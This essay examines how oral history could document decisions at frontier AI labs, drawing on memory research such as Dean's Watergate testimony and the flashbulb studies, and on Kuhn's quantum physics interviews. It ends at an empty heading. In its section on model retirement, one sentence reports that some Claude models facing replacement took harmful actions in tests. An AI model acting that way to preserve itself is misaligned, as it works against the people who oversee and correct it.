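# Documenting key decisions in frontier AI development through oral history

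## Oral history and the gaps in the record of AI companies

Oral history is the practice of recording planned interviews with people who took part in or witnessed past events, and archiving them for others to study. The term also covers the recordings and transcripts. Modern practice in the United States dates from 1948, when the historian Allan Nevins set up an interviewing programme at Columbia University. Historians have since applied the method to subjects including coal mining, particle physics and presidencies.

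Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are a newer subject for oral history. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit and gradually became a for-profit business. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google formed Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, in 2023 by merging its two main AI research groups. Historians will want to know what these companies decided and who objected, but much of the evidence is in private message threads or people's memories.

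### What separates oral history from other interviews

According to the *OHA Core Principles* of the Oral History Association, the American professional body, an oral history may cover a whole life or a single event. The interviewer asks questions based on prepared research, but the person interviewed, called the narrator, decides what is relevant and fit to share. The association acknowledges that the method relies on memory and that later circumstances influence what people recall.

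Archiving is as important to oral history as interviewing. The Oral History Association (2021) asks interviewers to find a repository during their first preparations that can preserve the recordings, enforce any signed agreement and give the public access. The usual agreement is a deed of gift, which sets who owns the interview and who may use it, when and how. It can include an embargo, an agreed period during which the interview stays closed. *What is Oral History*, a Trinity University library guide, reserves the term for interviews that have been recorded, processed and made available for general research. Under the definition James Madison University gives its students, President Richard Nixon's secret tapes of his White House conversations are not oral history, and neither are speeches, wiretaps or taped diaries, because they are not interviews.

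Several neighbouring forms do have an interviewer. They differ in who asks, who keeps the recording and who can check it.

| Form | Who asks | Who keeps the recording | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral history | An interviewer who has studied the subject | An archive, under a deed of gift | Anyone the deed admits, at once or after an embargo |
| News interview | A reporter | The reporter or the news outlet | Usually nobody outside the newsroom |
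| Podcast | A host | The host, who can edit it or take it down | Any listener, for the published cut only |
| Deposition (sworn testimony before trial) | Lawyers for the parties | The court reporter and the parties | The parties, and the public if the transcript enters the open court file |
| Social-science interview | A researcher, often with the same questions for everyone | The research team, often without names | Other researchers at most, who may not learn who spoke |

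Depositions put more pressure on people to tell the truth than oral history does, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution and a hostile lawyer can press for answers. But lawyers ask about what bears on the lawsuit and well-advised witnesses answer briefly, so depositions seldom explain why people thought as they did. Podcast interviews are public within days, so an executive speaks with investors, rivals and regulators in mind. An archive can offer to keep the same executive's interview closed for ten years in return for candour, though this does little for a former employee whose non-disparagement agreement bars any criticism of the company.

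### Whom to interview

Oral historians long focused on people whom official files left out. Studs Terkel interviewed steelworkers, Alessandro Portelli interviewed coal miners, and the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal agency, collected the narratives of formerly enslaved people. *Between Hype and History* (2026), a review from the Foundation for American Innovation, contrasts that tradition with *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025* by the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel interviewed about fifteen people who run and build the industry, including Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella. The reviewer defends this choice, arguing that outsiders have left a poor written record of the industry and that understanding it requires being in the room with the engineers.

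This has some merit, because Terkel could assume that executives' views were already recorded somewhere, while the files of frontier labs are closed to historians. By the reviewer's account, though, Patel asks mostly about ideas and trends and much less about his subjects' own careers. His interviews are therefore good evidence of what AI leaders believed, or wanted the public to think they believed, in a given month, but probably weaker evidence of how any particular decision was made.

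The people who know how a decision was made may hold junior posts. Higgins (2018), in *It Takes a Village*, describes the interview programme at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory where she was archivist. The lab's first director, Robert Wilson, disliked hierarchy so much that in eleven years it never had an organisation chart stable enough to send to the Atomic Energy Commission. Administrative assistants knew who talked to whom and what pressures a department was under, and some outlasted every head of their department. Wilson's first assistant had earlier worked for Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, and in her interview she compared how the men led and made decisions.

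About half of Higgins's interviews in the year before she wrote were with non-scientists, but the programme had started interviewing some groups late. Fermilab had employed scanners, mostly women, to search photographs from a particle detector for the tracks physicists wanted. Higgins found no interview with any of them. The equivalent people at an AI company might be the contractors who rated a model's answers, or the chief of staff who drew up the agenda for a release meeting.

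### Why the written record is thin

US law requires the government to keep at least some of its records and lets the public request them, but no comparable law gives historians access to the files of OpenAI or Anthropic. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes a president's official records public property. Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren't built to last* reports that in May 2026 a federal judge ordered White House staff to comply with the act, a month after the Justice Department had argued that Congress had no power to pass it. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request documents from federal agencies, though Jason Baron, a former director of litigation at the US National Archives, told the magazine that some requesters wait more than a decade.

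A company that keeps an archive decides what goes into it and who can see it. *What are business archives*, guidance from the UK's National Archives, describes a collection that the business itself accumulates and selects. The benefits it lists include evidence for legal disputes, material for advertising and favourable press coverage. The historian Gregg Mitman, drawing on his research into the Firestone tyre company, argued in Bunk's *Corporations Are Hiding Vast Troves of History From the Public* that firms with private archives have a unique power to disclose or hide their past. Historians can work around some of the gaps, but it takes years.

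Commercial success does not help preserve a company's records. Kirsch (2009), in *The Record of Business and the Future of Business History*, argued that the growing value of business records threatened their preservation and historians' access to them. Kirsch and Meister, in *Sherwood Archive Project*, also cited the fear of litigation and of e-discovery, the search of a company's digital files for evidence in a lawsuit. Their remedy was to work with a firm called Sherwood Partners to save the records of failed businesses. This approach works only after a company fails, so it offers little on a lab that prospers.

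Modern work tools also make decisions harder to document. Decisions take shape in email, chat apps and cloud documents, and a group can set its messages to delete themselves. Scientific American gives examples from government. US Cabinet officials discussed military plans on the encrypted app Signal, and the British prime minister Keir Starmer reportedly used disappearing WhatsApp messages. AI companies have the same tools, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, has testified that he sent directors his 2023 memo about the chief executive as a disappearing email. A call leaves no record unless somebody takes notes. Cloud documents can hold a detailed history of who changed what, but Thorsten Ries, who applies digital forensics to archives at the University of Texas at Austin, told the magazine that extracting the documents without the original passwords is itself a challenge.

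Public web pages are not much safer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compiles the dates when developers withdrew their models, but its record is incomplete because Google's page no longer lists models retired before November 2025, including the whole Gemini 1.5 family. For Anthropic's dates, the study relied on a copy in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves web pages through its Wayback Machine. That fallback is becoming less dependable too. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, wrote in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that The Guardian, The New York Times and Reddit now limit or block it, largely out of concern over how AI companies use it.

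### Models that no longer run

If a narrator recalls that staff delayed a model because it flattered its users, a researcher can test the model for flattery while it is still available. Once the company withdraws it, researchers lose the most direct way to check the recollection.

Companies withdraw models quickly. A census of 22 model retirements at three providers, discussed in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), found a median lifespan of 16.4 months. *When the Model Retires* (2026) records that OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and four other models for shutdown on 23 October 2026. OpenAI will remove GPT-5, a model from August 2025, from its standard developer service on 11 December 2026. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology and found 20,575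 that used a closed model (one that runs only on servers the provider controls) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A third of those papers used at least one model that no longer runs on any official service. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so a later reader often can't tell which model a paper tested.

Archivists and librarians have been raising this problem since at least 2025. Wiegert (2025), in *Preserving AI*, reported Thomas Padilla's warning that year in Inside Higher Ed that constantly updated and opaque AI systems could vanish before anyone worked out how to preserve them. Cohen (2026), in *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, described the two standard ways of saving old software: emulation, which builds a modern system that can run the old program, and migration, which converts the files to newer formats as the old ones become obsolete.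 Cohen, a library director, doubts that either will work for enormous models that keep changing and that nobody outside the company can download. Recording which model someone used is not enough either, because the same question gets a slightly different answer each time.

In *On Phantom Limbs, New and Old*, Scheinfeldt (2026) replied the next day that the record had never been complete. Other scientists of James Joule's day failed to repeat his experiments on heat because they lacked the manual skills he had learned in the brewing trade. Scheinfeldt calls a retired model "no more inaccessible than a dead scientist". This seems right as far as it goes, and it supports interviewing, because archivists record scientists while they are alive, and the people who built and tested a model will normally outlive it.

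Archiving models' outputs and preserving the models themselves are two partial remedies. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, had 13 models continue the same English and Czech texts and archived every response in full, so that a sample of each model's writing survives its shutdown. They started too late to include the original GPT-3 of 2020, which they call "probably lost forever", although OpenAI may still have a copy. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make old models available again one day but has not committed to doing so.

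Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement about its development and use, and keeps the transcript. These interviews are not oral history in the association's sense, because the company asks the questions, holds the record and decides who sees it.

### Decisions, debates and government action

A documentary project on frontier AI needs to cover three kinds of events, and the retirement of old models provides a small example of each.

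OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it, then announced that it would retire the model again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users told it they wanted more time to move their work elsewhere. The announcement records what OpenAI decided, the dates and a reason, but not who made the decision or who argued against it.

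Safety debates are harder to follow because only part of the argument happens in public. One of Anthropic's reasons for preserving weights was that, in tests, some Claude models facing replacement had taken harmful actions when they had no other recourse. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Anthropic Commits to Model Weight Preservation* argued over whether the company should also restart old models from time to time, and what that would cost. That exchange is public, but historians would have to interview Anthropic's staff to learn about any arguments they had before the announcement.

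Government action usually leaves behind a law or an order, and the historian's question is how officials arrived at it. The European Union's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems keep certain documents for ten years, and a separate article covers logs. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* notes that neither rule requires the model itself to stay available. A historian can't learn from the text of the Act whether its drafters considered and rejected such a requirement or never thought of it.

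### Documents of the time and later accounts

Historians first sort such evidence by when it was made. A contemporaneous document, such as an email, chat message, diary entry or set of minutes, dates from the time of the event. A retrospective account is what a participant says or writes afterwards, so every oral history is retrospective as evidence about the past. The same recording is also a contemporaneous document of the day of the interview. A 2026 interview about events in 2023 is therefore a recollection of those events, but direct evidence of the participant's opinions in 2026.

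A document written at the time of an event is not necessarily a first-hand account. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes teaching Japanese history with the diary of a 16-year-old girl who wrote about the Battle of Saipan in 1944. She was at school in the Japanese countryside, so she knew of the battle only through others, and diaries like hers were homework. Sand uses the diary to raise the questions of how a writer knew something and what shaped the writer's words. These questions apply to any source, including documents from an AI lab. An employee's chat message on the day of a dismissal may only repeat a rumour, and a manager who expects lawyers to read an email will word it with them in mind.

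The main reason to use both documents and interviews is that they tend to fail in different places. Documents are strong on dates, wording and sequence, and their writers did not yet know how things would turn out. But they often record a conclusion without the reasons, and they omit what everybody in the office already knew. Higgins would not build a detailed timeline of an experiment from interviews, but thinks they may be the best way to learn how a director managed people. She adds that records also contain errors and may miss how far daily practice strayed from the official version. Researchers can therefore use a dated message to correct a narrator's chronology, and a narrator's account to learn that the minutes left out the real argument.

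Agreement between sources strengthens a claim only if the sources are independent. Three books may describe a board meeting in the same terms because all three authors spoke to the same director, in which case they provide only one person's account. This is especially hard to detect in interview-based books and articles, because readers usually cannot consult the recordings and notes. With an archived interview, a later historian can look up who made a claim and ask how that person knew.

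## Experiments on memory for events and decisions

Narrators can misremember events they witnessed. Psychologists measure such errors by comparing what people recall with a record made at the time. Pansky, Koriat and Goldsmith (2005), in a chapter on eyewitnesses, call it virtually impossible to judge a recollection without an outside criterion of this kind. They also distinguish how much of an event someone recalls from how much of what they recall is right. A narrator who recalls little may therefore be more accurate than one who recalls a lot.

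### John Dean and the White House tapes

The most useful case for historians of decisions is John Dean's testimony about Watergate. In June 1973 Dean, who had been President Nixon's counsel, told a Senate committee about dozens of meetings on the White House's attempt to hide its part in a break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. Soon afterwards the committee learned that Nixon had secretly taped his conversations in the Oval Office. Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two of the meetings he had described.

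Dean had no diary, so he prepared by going through a file of newspaper clippings and trying to recall what he had been doing when each story appeared. From this he wrote a 245-page statement. He told the senators that he could not repeat Nixon's exact words but did remember the gist.

John Dean's Watergate testimony about his meeting with Nixon on 15 September 1972, given nine months later, was mostly inaccurate. Dean said that Nixon had opened by praising his work and had been pleased that the criminal case stopped at Gordon Liddy, one of the lesser figures. Nixon said neither thing in that part of the conversation. Dean also remembered warning the president that the matter might one day unravel. On the tape of the meeting, he instead predicted that nothing would "come crashing down" before the election.

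Dean's account of 21 March 1973, only three months earlier, was much better, at least for the first hour. He had gone in with a prepared report, including a line about a cancer on the presidency, and Neisser thinks he kept going over it afterwards. He remembered almost nothing of what was said after Robert Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, joined them. Nixon remarked several times that day that he could find a million dollars to pay off the burglars. Dean remembered this vividly, down to Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning towards Haldeman, but he placed it on 13 March, and the transcript for that day contains no such remark.

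Dean was still right on the main point, that Nixon knew of the cover-up and was willing to pay for silence, and the later trials vindicated him. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like his, which feel like a single episode but draw on a series of similar ones. Similarly, a former safety researcher could be right that executives kept pressing for an earlier release but wrong that the chief executive demanded it at a particular meeting. Such memories are good enough for describing how a company worked, but not for establishing who approved what on which day.

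Neisser studied one man and two conversations, and he guessed that Dean's ambition made him reconstruct more than most people would. But Neisser could check Dean's memory against a word-for-word record, which the larger studies since then have lacked.

### Remembering how one heard the news

Most of those studies concern flashbulb memories, which are vivid and confident memories of how one learned of a shocking public event. Researchers can collect first accounts from many people within days of the event and question the same people years later. Curci and Conway point out a weakness in this method, which is that researchers can't check the original experience and have to rely on indirect measures such as whether a person's accounts agree. A conflict shows that at least one account is wrong, but a person could also repeat the same error both times.

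On 29 January 1986, the day after the space shuttle Challenger exploded, 106 students at Emory University wrote down how they had heard the news. About 32 months later, Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked the 44 who were still there the same questions and published the results in *Phantom flashbulbs* (1992). One student had written the morning after that people walked into her religion class talking about the explosion. In 1988 she remembered seeing a newsflash on television in her dormitory room with her roommate, and she gave the top confidence score on every point.

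She was not unusual among the 44 students. According to *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales* (Harsch, 2010), the researchers scored each later account from 0 to 7, mostly on where the student had been, what they had been doing and who had told them the news. The average score was 2.95. Three students scored 7, and 15 scored 0 or 1. Only 11 remembered filling in the first questionnaire.

Harsch interviewed 40 of the students again six months later. Their confidence averaged 5.28 out of 7 but correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.29, just short of statistical significance). The most confident students were those whose second and third accounts agreed, whether or not either matched the first. If an executive has told the same story on three podcasts, that consistency is therefore little extra evidence that the story is accurate.

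Neisser and Harsch suspected that many students were recalling a real moment from later in the day instead of the one when they first heard the news. The share who said they had learned of the Challenger explosion from television rose from 21% to 45%, perhaps because they had all watched the footage afterward. Something similar could happen to an employee who heard of a colleague's dismissal in a corridor and read the company's statement that evening. If she recalls the statement as her first news, a historian who relies on her account will date her knowledge of the dismissal several hours too late.

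Talarico and Rubin (2003), in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, compared memories of the 11 September 2001 attacks with memories of ordinary events. On 12 September, they asked 54 Duke University students how they had heard the news, and also asked about an ordinary event from the previous few days, such as a party. They questioned a third of the students again after 7 days, a third after 42 and a third after 224. Both kinds of memory lost consistent details and gained inconsistent ones at about the same rate, but students became less confident in their memories of the ordinary event while staying confident in their memories of the attacks. Talarico and Rubin (2007), in *Flashbulb memories are special after all; in phenomenology, not accuracy*, found the same pattern over a year.

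*A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015) is the longest study of such memories to use repeated tests. The researchers began surveying people around the United States within about ten days of September 11, 2001, and 202 of them answered follow-up surveys 11, 35 and 119 months after the attacks. The participants were volunteers, not a representative sample of Americans. Six questions covered the circumstances in which each person heard the news, including where they were and what they were doing.

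After 11 months, 63% of the answers matched the first survey. The figure was about 56% after three years and 60% after ten, so almost all the forgetting took place in the first year. Confidence averaged above 4 on a 5-point scale throughout. Among those who rated their confidence at ten years, the correlation between confidence and consistency was only 0.07.

After ten years, 99.5% of people still answered at least five of the six questions, so they had replaced the details they had forgotten. Gaps in memory, such as those Ilya Sutskever admitted under oath about events at OpenAI, may therefore mislead a historian less than a smooth and complete account.

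Researchers disagree about how fast these memories decay. Hirst and colleagues contrast their flat curve with the findings of Schmolck, Buffalo and Squire, who reported in 2000 on memories of hearing the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial. After 15 months, half of those recollections were highly accurate and 11% contained major errors. After 32 months, only 29% were highly accurate and more than 40% contained major distortions. Kvavilashvili and colleagues studied 124 adults from the general population and found major distortions in just 7% of memories of 11 September after three years. The studies differed in events, participants and scoring rules, so a historian can't apply an error rate from them to an interview.

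The dissociation between confidence and accuracy is better established. Talarico (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Flashbulb Memory*, reports, as the early experiments did, that errors are as common in flashbulb memories as in ordinary ones, but that people hold flashbulb memories with unusual vividness and confidence. Researchers have since studied newer events, including the declaration of the COVID-19 alarm state in Spain. Aizpurua Sanz, Migueles Seco and Unibaso-Markaida (2025), in *Flashbulb memories for the declaration of the COVID-19 alarm state*, looked for differences between age groups.

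### Which errors get corrected

Hirst and colleagues also asked about the attacks themselves, such as how many planes the hijackers used and where President Bush was. People often corrected mistakes about these public facts from one survey to the next, but they were more likely to repeat mistakes about their own experience. One participant wrote in the first survey that she had been sitting in her office. In the next survey she wrote that she had been standing in the street, and three years after the attacks she still said she had been outside.

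This seems to be because newspapers and television kept supplying the public facts, while no outside source could tell people where they had been. The share who knew Bush's location fell from 90% to 60% in the first year. It rose to 85% in the 2004 survey, sent out shortly after Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* showed Bush hearing the news. Among people who had seen the film, it rose from 59% to 90%.

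Someone who worked at a frontier lab will likewise find its release dates and benchmark scores online, and will probably get them right in an interview. But who spoke against a release in a closed meeting isn't published, so an early mistake about that is likely to persist. If a film or book misreports the meeting, people who were there may also come to remember it that way, although Hirst and colleagues tested only a case in which the film was right.

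### Remembering one's own forecasts

Interviewers will often want to know what staff expected of a model before its release. The answers may be particularly unreliable, because what people have learned since then affects how they remember their expectations.

In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested how people remember their own predictions, using Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the visits, they asked students to estimate the probability of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Afterwards, they asked the students to recall their estimates and say which outcomes had occurred. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened, and lower ones to outcomes they believed had not. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

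Dean's testimony contains a natural example. By June 1973 the cover-up had collapsed, and he recalled having warned Nixon in September that it might. He changed his line about the cancer in the same way. He told the senators he had said it would kill the president himself, but on the tape he had said nothing so drastic. Neisser could not tell whether Dean altered the wording on purpose or his memory had shifted in his favor.

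Suppose that before a launch, half of a lab's staff thought a new model could help an amateur attack a company network, and half thought it could not. If criminals later use it this way, members of both groups will tend to recall having been more worried than they were. If the launch is uneventful, they will tend to recall having been less worried. An interviewer who relies on recollection alone will therefore understate how divided the staff were and how uncertain the decision was.

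An interviewer can look for a forecast written down at the time. Labs routinely produce these as risk assessments, predictions of test scores or bets between colleagues. The interviewer can then ask why the narrator chose the original figure. If there is no written forecast, the interviewer can still ask what the narrator did at the time, since actions such as asking for a delay or drafting a memo leave more evidence than expectations do. Memories of actions can also be invented, as Dean's memory of his warning was.

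### Witnesses who compare notes

People who live through a crisis together talk about it and adopt details from one another. Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan tested this in 2003 by showing pairs of people films of the same staged event. The members of each pair believed they had seen the same film, but their films were shot from different angles, so each person saw some things the other could not have seen. Some pairs then discussed the event before each person gave an individual account. Of those who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail they could only have learned from their partner.

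People who keep retelling a story together can forget which of them it happened to. The review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* covers research on how family members shape each other's memories by reminiscing, including a study in which twins disputed which of them had lived through an event. Colleagues at a small company could likewise sincerely disagree about who first proposed an idea or raised an alarm.

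This makes it even harder for historians to detect when several matching accounts come from one person, because the witnesses themselves may not know that they share a source. Interviewers can ask each narrator whom they have discussed the event with and what they have read about it. The answers will be incomplete, but they help later readers judge how independent the accounts are.

Talking with colleagues can spread errors, but it can also remind someone of something that really happened. An interviewer who has only the later accounts can't tell the errors from the accurate memories.

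### What interview technique can and cannot recover

In the 1980s the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed the cognitive interview to help police get more information from witnesses. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the surroundings again, to recall how they felt, and to report everything, however trivial. The interviewer may also ask the witness to recount events in reverse order or describe them from another position in the scene.

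The cognitive interview helps people recall more, with little change in accuracy. In a 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments), Günter Köhnken and colleagues found that it drew out considerably more correct details than a standard interview and slightly more wrong ones. About 85% of the details were correct, against 82% with the standard method. In 2010, Memon, Christian Meissner and Joanne Fraser also found a large gain in correct details and a small rise in errors. Most of these experiments used films or staged scenes and tested people soon afterwards, which is very different from asking a retired engineer about a decision made ten years earlier.

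Harsch tried the technique over a longer interval. In her 1989 interviews she used four tasks from the cognitive interview and four more of her own, such as imagining another way the student might have heard the news. None of the students who had given a wrong account recovered the original memory. She then showed them their own handwritten accounts from the day after the explosion, and still nobody claimed to remember it. One student who had first heard at a travel agency did not remember being there. Another suggested that his 1986 answers were wrong because he had filled in the questionnaire hastily.

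This matters for interviews that use documents. A narrator who reads her own old message may accept it as genuine but remember nothing more, in which case her agreement adds no evidence. Or she may explain the message away, and the interviewer will need another basis for deciding which version to believe. It would be sensible to copy the order Harsch used. She took a free account first, then tried the memory tasks, and showed the old record only at the end. An interviewer who starts with the document will never find out what the narrator would have said without it.

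Pressing a witness for exact words can make the testimony less accurate. Senator Howard Baker repeatedly asked Dean for Nixon's exact language at the September meeting. Dean at first answered carefully, conceding that one of his points was only an inference. Under further questioning, he wrongly agreed that his version of a compliment was close to Nixon's exact words. He then insisted that he had used the word "contained", which is not in the transcript. Neisser thought the questioning might even have raised Dean's credibility. Oral historians who want to know what someone said would do better to ask how sure the narrator is of the wording and to accept "I don't recall" as an answer.

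### Insiders and decisions they cared about

How well students remember news they heard on the radio is weak evidence of how well a chief scientist remembers a month of arguing over a release. Insiders take part in the event, understand it, think about it for years and have something to gain or lose from how it is told. Some of these differences probably improve memory and others distort it.

The evidence closest to the insider's position is more encouraging than the Challenger study. *Flashbulb Memories in the Communication of the Diagnosis of Visual Impairment* compared two accounts, given ten years apart, of how mothers learned that their child had a visual impairment. Of the mothers, 53.3% described how they got the news in the same terms both times, and nearly all the rest kept the meaning but changed the words. When a doctor had broken the news tactlessly, the two accounts always matched.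 The mothers may have settled on a story before the first interview, so the result is better evidence of stability than of accuracy.

*Archives of Memory* (1990), by the oral historian Alice Hoffman and her husband Howard, an experimental psychologist, examines his memories of serving in a mortar company in the Second World War. She interviewed him twice, some years apart, and they compared his accounts with each other and with military records. His stories were very stable over the years and largely matched the records. The Hoffmans proposed that people keep an "archival" memory, a limited set of experiences that they have selected and rehearsed until they hardly change. The study covered only one man, his wife was the interviewer, and his career did not depend on his answers.

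Having a stake in an event does not by itself keep memories of it consistent. Hirst and colleagues found that people who had suffered a loss or inconvenience in the September 11 attacks had no more consistent memories after ten years than others (59% against 61%). New Yorkers' memories were no more consistent than those of people elsewhere, though New Yorkers were more confident. The measure of loss was crude, since it counted both a cancelled day of work and an injured friend.

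Dean is still the best guide to what an ambitious insider remembers. He remembered the report he had prepared and delivered but forgot the discussion that followed once Haldeman came in. A researcher who wrote a memo against a launch will probably recount her own argument well and the executives' response less well. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* notes that memory for the exact words of a conversation declines markedly within days, while memory for the core of what people said lasts much longer.

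The same column describes how someone who always wears a seat belt can truthfully report wearing one in a crash without remembering it. Likewise, an engineer who ran release checks for years can reconstruct a launch from how launches usually went, and will usually be right. But he will be wrong about the launch where the company skipped a check, which is the one historians most want to know about. Asking how that launch differed from the others is better than asking him to describe it.

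### When the error is the evidence

Oral historians reply that errors of memory can be useful evidence. Alessandro Portelli studied the death of Luigi Trastulli, a young steelworker whom police killed in the Italian town of Terni in 1949, during a protest against Italy's joining NATO. Many of the people Portelli interviewed placed the death in 1953, during street fighting over mass layoffs at the steelworks. He argued that the layoffs were the great defeat of the workers' lives, and that moving Trastulli's death to 1953 gave it a cause that seemed worthy of it. For Portelli, oral sources show what people made of events, and errors can show this better than correct dates would.

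Alistair Thomson made a related argument from his interviews with Australian veterans of the First World War, some of whose stories reminded him of the script of the film *Gallipoli*. In *Anzac Memories* (1994) he described how men composed a past they could live with, drawing on the national legend of the Australian soldier and keeping quiet about experiences that didn't fit it. He studied the relationship between private story and public legend as a subject in itself.

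Harsch's results give this some experimental support. Students who saw that their memories had changed mostly preferred the new version, saying it better captured the gist of their experience. One student's later account named the wrong dormitory neighbour as the person who told him about the shuttle. He preferred that account because he saw a lot of that neighbour and hardly knew the one who had told him.

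Portelli's argument is a good reason to keep a mistaken passage in an archived interview, with a note, instead of cutting it. If former employees of a lab consistently remembered a colleague resigning after a launch when she had resigned before it, their mistake would suggest that they had come to see the launch as the cause. But Portelli could interpret the error in his interviews only because he knew the true date from other records. Where a company has kept its minutes private or never took any, a historian can't tell which memories are mistaken.

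It also does little to establish who decided what. Nobody disputed that Trastulli had died, and the people who misdated his death did not falsely accuse anyone by doing so. But someone who misremembers who overruled a safety team wrongly blames a living person. The student in Harsch's study remembered someone he saw every day in place of a near stranger, and an employee asked who told her that the launch was going ahead could just as sincerely name the manager she usually dealt with.

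## Interview archives in physics, biology and computing

The memory experiments mostly tested how well people remembered news, not their own work. In the early 1960s the historian of science Thomas Kuhn came closer to testing memory of work, though that was not his aim. His team interviewed the surviving founders of quantum physics about discoveries up to half a century old. It also collected their letters and drafts, which it could sometimes use to check what they said.

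### Physicists and their letters

Kuhn's project, Sources for History of Quantum Physics, ran from 1961 to 1964 and was sponsored by two American learned societies. The physicist John Wheeler, who chaired their joint committee, explained why the project was urgent in the American Philosophical Society's *Preface* to the project's report. Albert Einstein had died in 1955, and Erwin Schrödinger died in January 1961 while the committee was still forming. Wheeler added that conferences and the telephone had replaced many of the letters that historians used to rely on.

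*Activities and Procedures*, by Kuhn, Heilbron and colleagues, reports about 175 interviews with about 95 people. Potters (2026) uses a later count of over 200 interviews with 100 people in *Why would you expect me to remember that?*.

Nobody on the team had worked on the history of quantum physics before, so they spent most of the first year on research, including short biographies of about 170 physicists. They spent up to four weeks writing an outline of topics for an interview and sent it to the physicist at least a week ahead. Physicists who wrote back that the outline had reminded them of forgotten episodes were often the most useful interviewees.

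Harsch took her students' own accounts before showing them any record, the reverse of Kuhn's order. Kuhn's method probably prompted more memories, but it is now hard to tell which the physicists remembered themselves and which they took from the outline. A reasonable compromise would be to send a narrator topics and dates, and hold back documents until the narrator has told the story unaided.

Even with this preparation, Kuhn was disappointed. He told the National Science Foundation, which paid for the project, that his team very seldom got useful answers to technical questions. A year later he reported that almost nobody could say much about where new ideas had come from or how other physicists had received them. Most of the narrators were in their seventies or eighties, but age was only part of the problem. In the team's words, memory is "a sieve and not a random one", and the version of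 a theory that turned out to be correct tends to displace memories of the failed attempts before it.

The clearest case is Niels Bohr. In 1913 he published a model of the atom that explained the Balmer formula for the wavelengths of some of the light that hydrogen emits. Kuhn and John Heilbron, the other main interviewer, suspected from hints in his letters and the published paper that Bohr had worked out a detailed model before he saw that the formula was relevant. They asked him about it repeatedly. Bohr called the questions silly and insisted that he could have done no significant work on models without the formula. Documents found later proved that he had done significant work without it.

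Kuhn and Heilbron wrote that errors like Bohr's were typical of their interviews. Bohr was the best possible witness, and he was consistent and emphatic, so a historian without the documents would have had little reason to doubt him. A researcher at a frontier lab could just as sincerely deny that colleagues had ever relied on a safety method that the lab later dropped.

Some physicists talked easily, but they had often already written or lectured on the subject, and the interviewers found it very difficult to get beyond that established account. They met someone with an almost photographic memory of an important episode only about twice. An interview could come to a halt if too many questions drew the answer "I don't remember."

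The same people talked fluently about their homes, schools and universities. Narrators also revealed the most about their technical work when telling their life stories, so Kuhn and colleagues concluded that any future project should be openly autobiographical from the start. They suggested interviewing very few people at length, at least in the first years.

Kuhn often failed to follow up on such material himself. Physicists had come to regard James Franck's 1914 experiments with Gustav Hertz as the first confirmation of Bohr's model, but Franck told Kuhn that he had read Bohr's paper only in 1916, while in hospital as a soldier. Kuhn went back to asking when Franck had first heard of the idea. As Potters points out, he never asked how Franck had got hold of the paper in a wartime hospital. Someone interviewing a lab's staff could make the same mistake by asking what a test found but not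 how the result reached the people who decided on the release.

Interviews were the project's main purpose, but the team judged that letters, drafts, notebooks and publications from the period would remain historians' most important resource. Few narrators had kept their old papers, so the team also approached the families of dead physicists and wrote to about 250 European institutions, of which about 60% replied. The team filled about 100 rolls of microfilm, and Bohr's scientific correspondence alone came to more than 6,000 letters. Collecting such documents would be the hardest part of Kuhn's method to repeat for AI, because an engineer's messages usually belong to the company, unlike the letters a physicist's widow could lend.

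Written recollections need checking too. Wheeler's preface dates Bohr's last interview to Saturday 17 November 1963, the day before Bohr died. The year should be 1962, when Bohr died and 17 November fell on a Saturday. Wheeler made this mistake even though he chaired the committee and was writing no more than five years after the event.

Turning a two-hour tape into a usable transcript took five or six days of skilled work, though software has since reduced the time needed. Editors removed false starts and repetitions without marking where, and the team advised anyone who depended on a detail to check the tape. The American Institute of Physics (AIP), whose own oral history collection grew out of Kuhn's project, tells readers of its *Robert Oppenheimer on his early years and quantum physics* that the transcript differs from the recording in places. False starts can be useful evidence, since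 a narrator who begins with one date and corrects it to another is less sure than the clean transcript suggests.

Historians used the material. *On the history of the quantum* (van Dongen, Dieks and colleagues) describes an intense period of work on the history of quantum theory that began with Kuhn's project. By the end of the 1970s interest had moved elsewhere, perhaps because fewer scholars both knew the physics and had the historical sense. AI archives could face the same difficulty. A historian in 2060 may not know what a given benchmark measured, so the interviewer's briefing notes are worth keeping with the recording, as Kuhn's team kept theirs.

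### Interviewing during the dispute

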